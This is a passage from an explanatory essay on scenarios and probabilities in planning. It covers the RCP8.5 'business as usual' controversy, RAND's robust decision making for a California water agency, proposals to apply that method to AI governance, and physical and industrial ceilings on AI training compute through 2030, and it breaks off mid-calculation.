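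Users started to supply their own probabilities. In July 2001 two climate scientists who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. This method is hazardous because publishing more scenarios can change the probabilities even when nothing in the world has changed. If 8 of 40 scenarios have very high emissions, equal weights give such emissions a 20% chance. If modellers then publish ten more variants of those eight, the chance rises to 36% (18 of 50).

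In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the IPCC team, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that scientists usually get probabilities from events that repeat, but humanity will choose its emissions for this century only once. They also argued that people react to forecasts, so a published probability can change the choices it describes.

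The argument about repetition is too broad. If the lack of repeated cases ruled out probabilities for emissions, it would also rule them out for the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet, which nobody has observed either. The argument about reactions does distinguish the two cases, because people can change emissions in response to a forecast, while for a given amount of warming the ice will melt at the same rate regardless of what glaciologists publish.

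### Forecasts that change what they predict

An invented example shows how much trouble such reactions can cause. Suppose that high emissions have a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that governments respond to a published probability *f* by tightening their policies, which cuts the true chance to 0.4 − 0.5*f*. A forecaster who publishes 40% brings the true chance down to 20%. If she corrects her forecast to 20%, governments relax and the true chance goes up to 30%. The only number that stays true after she publishes it is the solution of

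*f* = 0.4 − 0.5*f*,

which is about 27%. Someone who shares Schneider's view can say that she should publish 27%. To find that number, though, she has to know how strongly governments will respond to her, as well as everything else that drives emissions.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose investors will pay for a large expansion of chip factories only if they expect AI companies to buy the chips. If a forecaster puts the chance of the expansion above one half, the investors invest and the true chance is 80%. If she puts it lower, they hold back and the true chance is 20%. Both 80% and 20% are then accurate forecasts. More evidence about chips would not help her choose between them, and her choice affects whether the factories get built.

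### Probabilities for whom?

Three years after the exchange, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues made a broader case against relying on expert consensus about probabilities. They warned that experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, so that planners who trust them prepare for too few dangers. They also thought that decision-makers would believe whichever forecasts suited their values, and would mistake a number that summarises opinions for a fact about the world.

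Lempert and colleagues proposed starting from the available policies and asking what probability would change the choice between them, as with the 40% and 75% thresholds for the ministry's testing laboratory. An analyst might find that one policy beats another whenever climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is more likely than not to exceed 3.5 °C. Analysts still have to choose which models, ranges and policies to compare, and Lempert and colleagues accept that this makes their approach in many respects more subjective than forecasting.

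They thought probability distributions were valuable for many physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity, which researchers had estimated by comparing model runs with temperatures since 1856. They found distributions less convincing for the social and economic causes of emissions, which influence one another and may work differently in this century than in the last.

How useful a probability is depends on whether the user can influence emissions, and the IPCC's scenarios had to serve both kinds of user. A government negotiating emissions cuts gains little from an estimate of how much it will cut, because it is about to decide that itself. An engineer designing a flood wall in London cannot change the world's emissions, and if nobody tells her how likely the high pathway is, she has to guess, as Schneider predicted.

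### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

In 2007 climate modellers needed new scenarios quickly. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the scenario writers first picked a few pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations that would span 99% of the published scenarios, and postponed working out which social and economic developments could lead to each one. They called the highest RCP8.5, for "representative concentration pathway". The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy trapped compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

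Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, note that RCP8.5 represented the top tenth of the scenarios available in 2007. Those scenarios were not designed to be equally likely, so this ranking does not mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance. Its level was set by ranking existing scenarios, whereas the level of H++ was set by adding up what each known cause could contribute.

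In the RCP8.5 scenario, the population reaches about 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, energy efficiency improves only modestly, and governments adopt no climate policies. People burn far more coal to meet the demand for energy. SSP5-8.5, the version for the next generation of climate models, reaches about the same forcing with fewer and much richer people.

Climate researchers had long called a world without climate policy "business as usual". RCP8.5 took on the name because it described such a world, although it was near the top of a wide range of no-policy scenarios. For example, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a South Korean study from 2021, treated the 4.8 °C of warming under RCP8.5 as what would happen if current emissions continued, and compared it with 2.8 °C under a lower pathway to measure the effect of policy.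 According to *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026), the president of the US National Academy of Sciences and a former IPCC co-chair wrote that same year that "business as usual" was still an accurate description of RCP8.5.

The label also exaggerates past success. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), an essay reposted by Skeptical Science, puts the average warming in no-policy scenarios at about 3.5 °C by 2100. Policy and cheaper clean technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C from that baseline, but would seem to have lowered it by 1.7 °C if RCP8.5 were the baseline instead.

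### The criticism of 2020 and the replies

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters attacked the "business as usual" label in *Nature* in January 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of recoverable coal, and that existing policies would lead to about 3 °C of warming. They wanted researchers to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios, which reopened the 2001 argument over whether to do so. Opponents answered that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly corrections later. The climatologist Michael Mann also disputed the commentary in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), where he contrasted its 3 °C with the 3 to 5 °C typically cited from IPCC projections.

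Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, noting that the world's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They thought it was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies, and argued that most decisions concern those decades, not 2100. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* quotes their conclusion: "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it."

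A match over 15 years is weak evidence, because economies change slowly and scenarios that start from the same place take decades to separate. For a similar reason, two sea level projections could not be distinguished using the tide gauge at Southend. When other researchers applied the same test to the newer scenarios, two middle scenarios fitted much better than SSP5-8.5.

Schwalm and his co-authors also answered that climate models leave out some of the carbon that forests and soils will release as they warm, so RCP8.5 could still be the best guide to the mid-century climate. This defence relies on one error offsetting another. The projected temperature might be about right, but a planner who used the same scenario to estimate demand for coal ports would badly overestimate it.

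### The new high end

The scenario writers have now dropped RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios for CMIP7, the latest round of coordinated climate model runs. They call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower.

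In the High scenario, emissions are as high as its developers judge plausible. Nationalism and trade barriers wreck international climate policy, governments repeal existing measures, and material shortages may stop renewables from getting cheaper. The developers also checked the scenario's fossil fuel use against the physical supply. It far exceeds the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices, but stays below the estimated total, which includes undiscovered and expensive deposits. To avoid repeating the old confusion, they state that High is not business as usual.

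The emissions in the table are from *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke 2026). The warming figures for SSP5-8.5 and the final scenarios are from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026).

| Scenario | CO₂ from fossil fuels to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 7,380 | 4.7 |
| High, provisional (April 2026) | 4,349 | almost 3.5 |
| High, final | 3,438 | 3.3 |
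| Medium, final (policies of 2025 continue) | 2,528 | 2.9 |

Emissions in the High scenario fell by a fifth between April and July, when results from full energy and economic models replaced provisional figures. The instruction to go as high as plausible did not change, so it evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities, because estimating them requires judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect High to be less likely than the middle scenarios. They removed SSP5-8.5 based on a judgement of probability, but gave no number that anyone could check.

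Critics think they should have gone further. AEI's *The apocalypse machine rolls on* criticizes scenario writers for still choosing a level of emissions first and then looking for assumptions to justify it. This hardly matters for a climate model, which needs only emissions and land use, since quite different societies can produce similar amounts. But it is a serious problem for a planner who wants to know whether any chain of causes leads to that level of emissions. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Pielke cites a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel, who showed that carbon per unit of energy had been falling worldwide since 1900 without any climate policy. Pielke therefore rejects the explanation that policy and cheap renewables made the old high end implausible.

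President Donald Trump took the retirement of RCP8.5 as an admission that the projections had been wrong, while RealClimate describes it as a routine update. Figures from Hausfather and colleagues suggest that about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference between RCP8.5 and the present outlook reflects real progress, and that the other 1.0 °C comes from using a high-end case as the baseline. Some of the progress may be a response to warnings based on RCP8.5. Emissions data cannot show how much, because emissions can be the same whether people heeded a warning or the warning was mistaken.

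### Inputs and responses

Very high warming is possible even without very high emissions. Sarofim and colleagues combined 10,000 emissions pathways, based on experts' estimates of population, economic growth and carbon intensity, with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. Only three of the pathways (0.03%) had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, but radiative forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre in 0.5% of the combined runs by 2100 and in about 7% by 2150.

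The main reason is that a warmer world may absorb less carbon and release more methane, so moderate emissions can sometimes produce an extreme result. Part of the gap comes from how the scenario is defined, as most newer climate models give SSP5-8.5 itself a forcing of about 8.9. The 0.03% figure also rests on three pathways at the edge of what the experts imagined. Sarofim and colleagues still consider a scenario at 8.5 useful, including to show what the climate could be like after 2100.

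Climate researchers mostly use scenarios for emissions, which people control, and probabilities for the physical response of the carbon cycle and the ice. For example, Hausfather reports a one-in-four chance that warming will exceed 4 °C by 2150 under the Medium scenario. Under the High scenario, it could exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. An engineer can combine these results with her own odds for each scenario, and change those odds later without rerunning a climate model.

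AI planners can divide their problem in a similar way. Spending on chips is an input that company boards and governments decide, and forecasts can sway them. The capability gained from a given amount of compute is closer to a physical response. Developers can measure it over many training runs, and publishing a forecast does not change the result of a run.

The division is less clear for AI than for ice. Algorithms improve partly because companies choose to pay for research, and AI models that do research can speed this up, much as warming can release more carbon. Even if a planner had shown that very high spending on chips was implausible, they would still have to consider what capabilities a moderate amount of compute could produce.

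## Robust decision making in California's water planning

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which uses computers to test plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. It follows their advice to start from the available policies and ask what probability would change the choice between them. After 2005 they tried it on a southern California water supplier's long-term plan.

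The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people and thought it might serve 300,000 more by 2025. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, puts groundwater at 56% of its supply, imports at 32% and recycled water at only 1%. The agency's 2005 plan called for 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. Its managers were confident that this would be enough if the future climate resembled the past. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports that they had not yet considered how climate change could affect the plan.

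The researchers first wrote scenarios in the traditional way. They picked the two drivers they thought most important, the climate and the agency's success in meeting its own goals, and combined them into four futures. In a slightly warmer and wetter climate, the agency never ran short of water. In a hotter and drier one, it ran short in 19% of years if it met its goals and in 42% if it missed them.

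A manager could reasonably conclude that the agency should concentrate on meeting its goals. But the researchers had chosen the two drivers before they ran the model, so they might have missed something else that could ruin the plan.

### Two hundred futures

For the larger analysis, the researchers adapted a computer model called WEAP, which tracks the water that flows into, through and out of a region. They listed its uncertain inputs, including temperature and rainfall, how much rain would seep into the ground, the effect of climate change on imports, the progress of the recycling programme, the efficiency of new homes and the future cost of each source.

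Each input needed a range. For the climate, the team combined 21 climate models, giving more weight to those that reproduced the past well and agreed with the others. By 2030, summers were likely to be 0.1 to 2.1 °C warmer, and winter rainfall was likely to change by between −19% and +8%. The team then generated hundreds of local weather sequences with trends like these, while preserving many of the statistical patterns in the local weather record. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management Planning* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) describes the method for generating them.

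The researchers drew 200 combinations of inputs and simulated the agency's plan to 2040 under each one. They added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages, pricing the missing water at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. In one benign future the total was $3.3 billion, with no shortages. In one adverse future it was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages. They counted the plan as failing if it cost more than $3.75 billion, about 20% more than it would cost if all the agency's assumptions held. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

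That does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers left out wetter futures, in which the plan did well. Rainfall declined in all 200 futures they kept. They also counted each run equally, however likely its inputs were. Reading the result as a probability treats the runs as equally likely, much as two climate scientists gave 35 emissions scenarios equal weight in 2001.

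Under a fixed cost limit, a plan may also fail in futures where the agency could not have done any better, because every plan may exceed the limit in a severe enough drought. Analysts who want to exclude those failures can instead record each plan's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A manager can do little with a list of 120 futures in which a plan fails. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) proposed using statistics to pick out the few futures that matter most to a decision. This step, known as scenario discovery, looks for simple conditions that most of the failures share.

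Suppose a water company tests its plan in 20 futures that differ only in rainfall and imports, and the plan fails in eight.

| | Imports unchanged | Imports down 10% | Imports down 20% | Imports down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall unchanged | works | works | works | works |
| Rainfall down 5% | works | works | works | fails |
| Rainfall down 10% | works | works | fails | fails |
| Rainfall down 15% | works | works | fails | fails |
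| Rainfall down 20% | works | fails | fails | fails |

An analyst wants to describe the failures as a rectangular region of this table, such as "imports down by at least 20%". Two measures show how well a region does this:

- **Coverage** is the number of failures inside the region divided by the number of all failures.
- **Density** is the number of failures inside the region divided by the number of all futures inside it.

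The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a region that contains every future and repeatedly cuts away one edge, choosing the cut that leaves the highest density. In this example, an edge is an outer row or column. Cutting the column with unchanged imports removes five futures and no failures, which raises the density from 40% (8/20) to 53% (8/15). Cutting the row with unchanged rainfall would raise it only to 50% (8/16), so PRIM cuts the column.

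| Region | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| Imports down at least 10% | 15 | 8 | 100% | 53% |
| Imports down at least 20% | 10 | 7 | 88% | 70% |
| Imports down at least 20%, rainfall down at least 5% | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| Imports down at least 20%, rainfall down at least 10% | 6 | 6 | 75% | 100% |

With real data, PRIM removes only a small share of the futures at each step, often about 5%, so one poor cut does little damage. This is why its name includes the word "patient".

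The analyst still has to choose a region. The region in the last row contains only failures but leaves out two others. The region above it leaves out only one failure but includes a future in which the plan works. The choice depends on whether the company would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger.

Coverage and density are less sensitive to the choice of futures than the overall share of failures is. If the analyst adds ten futures with rising rainfall in which the plan works, the share of failures drops from 40% to 27%. The coverage and density of the last two regions do not change, because the new futures lie outside them and add no failures.

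In the Inland Empire, the search found that the plan was likely to become very expensive when three conditions held together: rainfall declined greatly, climate change cut imports heavily, and less rain seeped into the groundwater basin. According to Lempert, these conditions explain 70% of the high-cost futures, though RAND's accounts of the study give different figures.

The agency controlled none of the three conditions that the search identified. The original four scenarios had not varied two of them, imports and seepage. They had varied the agency's success in meeting its goals, but the search did not identify that as one of the conditions. The agency still had good reason to meet its goals, but meeting them all would not rule out serious trouble.

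### Acting now or later

The researchers then compared the agency's plan with eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately, such as using water more efficiently, recycling it sooner or capturing storm water to refill the basin, and made no later changes. The other four included a trigger. If its five-year average reserves fell below a set level, the agency would promote efficiency further and capture more storm water.

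Adding the trigger to the existing plan cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30. Combining it with some early measures cut the number further, and taking all the measures at once prevented almost every failure. London's planners also used triggers in their adaptive pathways, but RAND could count how many failures a trigger would prevent. RAND assumed that the agency would act each time its reserves fell below the threshold, but a real agency might spend a few years arguing about the figures first.

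Early action would not normally come free, and at this point the analysts need probabilities again. Suppose that the agency's plan costs $5.3 billion if the dangerous conditions occur and $3.3 billion if they do not, as in the two futures above. Imagine a more cautious plan that costs $3.9 billion and $3.5 billion. If *q* is the probability of the dangerous conditions, the cautious plan has the lower expected cost when

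3.5 + 0.4*q* < 3.3 + 2.0*q*,

which is true when *q* is above 12.5%. Board members who put the chance at 20% and at 60% could therefore both vote for the cautious plan.

The thresholds for the ministry's AI testing laboratory came from the same kind of calculation, except that someone had to define "slow" and "fast" progress in advance. Scenario discovery finds the conditions whose probability matters, but it does not remove every judgement about likelihood. Costs vary among the futures in which the dangerous conditions occur, so an analyst who averages them gives each future a weight.

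The agency hardly needed this last step. It estimated that many local sources would become cheaper than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce the risk. The only drawbacks RAND mentions are harder to measure, such as the use of staff time and political capital. The Inland Empire is therefore a fairly easy test of the method, because people don't have to agree on how likely a danger is if the precautions pay for themselves.

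### What the agency and its public made of it

Lempert reports that the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term, and to monitor its supplies and adapt later. The agency also used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan to partner agencies and local groups. Both accounts come from the institute that developed the method, and they make it hard to tell how much the agency would have invested without the analysis.

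RAND presented its findings at four workshops for the agency's staff, local elected officials and community representatives. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) summarises the first three, which compared the new method with traditional scenarios and with probabilistic forecasts. Participants found the results of scenario discovery more useful for planning than traditional scenarios, but strongly disagreed that the results were easy to explain to decision-makers.

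After the fourth workshop, 75% of participants had more confidence in the ability of the agency's planners to manage the effects of climate change. But 40% now considered bad outcomes more likely. Some may have learned this from the climate projections. Others may have seen failures in most of 200 dry futures and mistaken that proportion for a probability, which the method is meant to prevent.

Other water managers have since used the method on a larger scale. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states applied it to the Colorado River in a study completed in 2012. *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley* (Miro, 2022) tested another Californian supplier's plans in 1,872 futures and identified warning signs that demand might soon exceed supply. Still, *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty for Planning Water Systems Adaptation to Global Change* (EGU, 2026),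 a conference programme written by researchers who work on such methods, says that practical use of them remains limited.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

Several people have proposed using robust decision making for AI governance. One suggests simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents, each with its own goals and rules of behaviour, and testing policies in tens of thousands of runs. The proposal includes outlines of two such models, one about fairness in AI systems and the other about existential risk, both described there as rough and preliminary.

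Another proposal, from 2026, is for an open-source model that policy institutes could adapt to their own plans, possibly with a consultancy's help. Users would explore shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and decide in advance which signs should lead them to change their plans. A related project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, still used probabilities. Its developers planned to turn a map of the arguments about AI risk into a model that uses experts' estimates, which users could replace with their own.

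Robust decision making for AI has not advanced much beyond this. The 2026 proposal reported no known modelling of this kind for AI governance and invited readers to take up the idea. The EMA Workbench, an existing software package, can already do the sampling and the search for failures, but there is no trusted model of AI that could do what WEAP did for water.

WEAP is largely a form of bookkeeping. Water that enters a basin either leaves it or stays there, and engineers can compare the model's results with past records. A similar model for AI would have to estimate capabilities from compute and algorithmic efficiency, then the benefits and harms of those capabilities, and then how much harm a policy would prevent. Developers can measure some of the first step in their training runs. For the later steps, analysts would have to rely mostly on assumptions about how companies, governments and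 criminals behave.

Analysts can test a plan in several rival models. If the plan fails in all of them, it doesn't matter which model is right. If it fails in only one, they have learned which disagreement the decision depends on, but they haven't resolved it.

Triggers would also be harder to use for AI. The water agency measured its own reserves and had time to average them over five years. At the pace of late 2026, the time horizon of the best AI models would double nearly 17 times in five years. The 2026 proposal warns that when companies or governments keep information secret, a trigger may go off only when it is already time to act. If several institutes relied on versions of the same model, a flaw in it could mislead them all at once.

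Choosing the ranges may be the most difficult part. Suppose a regulator's testing programme can cope with a thousandfold rise in effective compute over three years, or tenfold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the programme fails when algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of more than 2.5 a year.

Analysts who sample that factor evenly between 1 and 3 will see the programme fail in 25% of their futures. If they extend the range to 11 because they think AI could greatly speed up its own development, they will see it fail in 85%. If they stop at 2.4, they will never see it fail. The threshold of 2.5 does not depend on the range, so a planner can use it and ignore the percentages, but only if the analysts sampled far enough to find it. Search algorithms cannot determine how far to sample, so the analysts need evidence about how fast compute and algorithms could improve and what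 would stop them from improving faster.

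## How much computing power AI could have: limits from physics, electricity and chips

Researchers have estimated the most computing power that the laws of physics would ever allow AI to have, and the most that companies could have by 2030 given the time they need to build power stations and chip factories. The physical limit is of little use for testing a three-year or four-year plan, although it starts from firmer science.

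### What physics would allow

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could gain from more efficient chips, more chips and better software. It is a short note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Forethought calls it rough.

The estimate for chips begins with a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is

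*k* × *T* × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. One joule can therefore pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. To convert erasures into arithmetic, Forethought considered an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one. The operation loses eight bits, which Forethought rounded up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts present chips at about 10¹³, so they could become three million times as efficient, a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

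Landauer's limit follows from physics, but the figure of ten erasures is an assumption about how chips do arithmetic. If anyone can build reversible computers, which would avoid erasing information, the limit wouldn't apply to them.

Forethought used the energy supply to estimate how many AI chips could run. It estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and assumed that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together these allow 300,000 times as many chips of the same efficiency, or 5.5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the sun's light would add another nine orders of magnitude. The share of energy that people would give to AI is a guess, unlike the sun's output, which is fixed by physics.

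Forethought bases its software estimate on an analogy with the brain. It takes a human lifetime of learning to be worth about 10²⁴ FLOP and imagines a future model trained with 10²⁹. The model would use 100,000 times as much compute to learn as a person does, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude for improvement if an operation in the model can be as useful as one in the brain. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain evolved through blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

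This result depends heavily on which model is compared with a person. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP were as capable as a human, the initial gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of five.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | Analogy with the brain, and judgement |
| More efficient chips | 6 | Landauer's limit, and an assumption about arithmetic |
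| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | Sunlight, and guesses about how people would use it |
| **Total with energy captured on Earth** | **23** | |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 9 | The sun's output |
| **Total with all the sun's energy** | **32** | |

More than half of the 23 orders of magnitude come from the analogy. Forethought also rounded two of the figures down before adding them, which alone lowers the total by one order of magnitude.

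### Why the physical limit is too loose

If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take 23 years to use up Forethought's total of 23 orders of magnitude. Even if that total is a billion times too high, the remaining 14 orders of magnitude would last until 2040, so plans for 2030 would not need to change.

An ultimate limit is useful when reality could come close to it, as with the glaciers in van de Wal and colleagues' sea level estimate. The limit for the ice sheets is less useful to engineers designing London's flood walls, who do not plan for the sea level rise of more than 60 m that complete melting would cause.

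Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that it is worth working out what engineering could achieve long before anyone can do it. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry one there and that gunpowder could not. The essay concedes that it picked successful examples, and that such work can show that a technology is possible but not when it will exist.

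Physical limits will not stop chips from improving before 2030, so a planner can set those limits aside and concentrate on what takes a long time to build. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, that present chip technology has room for a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years.

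### Four ceilings for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The first constraint was electricity. Data centres in the United States had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW), and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Growth of 15% a year would bring capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The team guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to a single training run. That run would get about 26% of the AI capacity, or 8 GW.

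To see what 8 GW could do, the team started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts (MW) for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 5,000 times as large. But the team expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the gain, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW.

The same run would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Production was growing fast, and the team's median projection was that 100 million would be available for one run. The main obstacles to making more chips were packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of the memory itself.

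Models also need data, which developers count in tokens, or fragments of words. By a common rule, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

compute = 0.3 × tokens².

The public web has about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply. Models can also generate training data, which these estimates exclude.

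The last constraint was the time signals take to travel. Training proceeds in steps, and after each one all the chips must share their results. If a company linked data centres across the United States with an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run could have at most 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per step, the model would train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre limited training more than the distance between sites did.

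| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The team concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) later used these constraints in their paper for the OECD, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

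These ceilings are partly a forecast, though they look like a high-end scenario. The team guessed the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each input and ran simulations in which, for instance, fast growth in power tended to go with fast growth in chips. It also chose cautious inputs, assuming that nobody would add power faster than utilities and independent analysts expected. A high-end scenario should therefore exceed 2 × 10²⁹.

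### The build-out to late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest AI supercomputers has grown at a similar pace since 2019, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

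Training runs have grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest language model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by using a larger share of them, and that share cannot keep growing forever.

The largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI expected one with 1.1 million by July 2026. In November 2026, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power for computing hardware, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That site had reached the low end of the 2024 range for single sites four years early.

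Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center had been doubling every ten months. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028. But the largest site under construction that Epoch knows of, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have only 2.26 GW when it is finished that spring. A company could still build a larger one by then, since the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years. But delays are common, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast that Fairwater would be finished by September 2027 rather than spring 2028.

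The shortage in the AI chip supply chain has moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. High-bandwidth memory then ran short, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the leading supplier. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and the advanced factories that make the processors to become a more serious constraint after that.

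Analysts disagree about how much electricity limits AI computing power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest limit in America, while an Epoch newsletter of December 2025 argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Part of the dispute is about what "power" means. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* points out that the country has enough energy but is slow to connect new plants and users to the grid. The median power plant's wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

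Grids are built for the few hours of highest demand and have spare capacity at other times. A Duke University study suggested that using this capacity could offer a way round the queue. The existing grid could serve nearly 100 GW of new demand if power users cut their annual consumption by 0.5%, in planned reductions lasting less than three hours on average (Mother Jones, 2025).

Even AI's current power capacity is uncertain. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* cites a 2025 report by Epoch and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that put AI capacity in the United States at around 5 GW. Epoch later estimated about 30 GW worldwide for the last quarter of 2025. Most of the large sites Epoch tracks are American, so capacity in other countries is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

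### A high-end scenario for 2030

These data are enough to build a scenario the way van de Wal and colleagues did for sea-level rise. The scenario estimates how large a training run a US company could finish by the end of 2030 if each constraint were as loose as known mechanisms allow.

Suppose that the run starts on 1 July 2030 and lasts 180 days. Epoch's 2024 study thought runs would exceed six months only if progress in chips or algorithms slowed, so a planner should not combine a very long run with very fast improvement in chips. An H100-equivalent does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run uses 30% of that in practice, each one contributes

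2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

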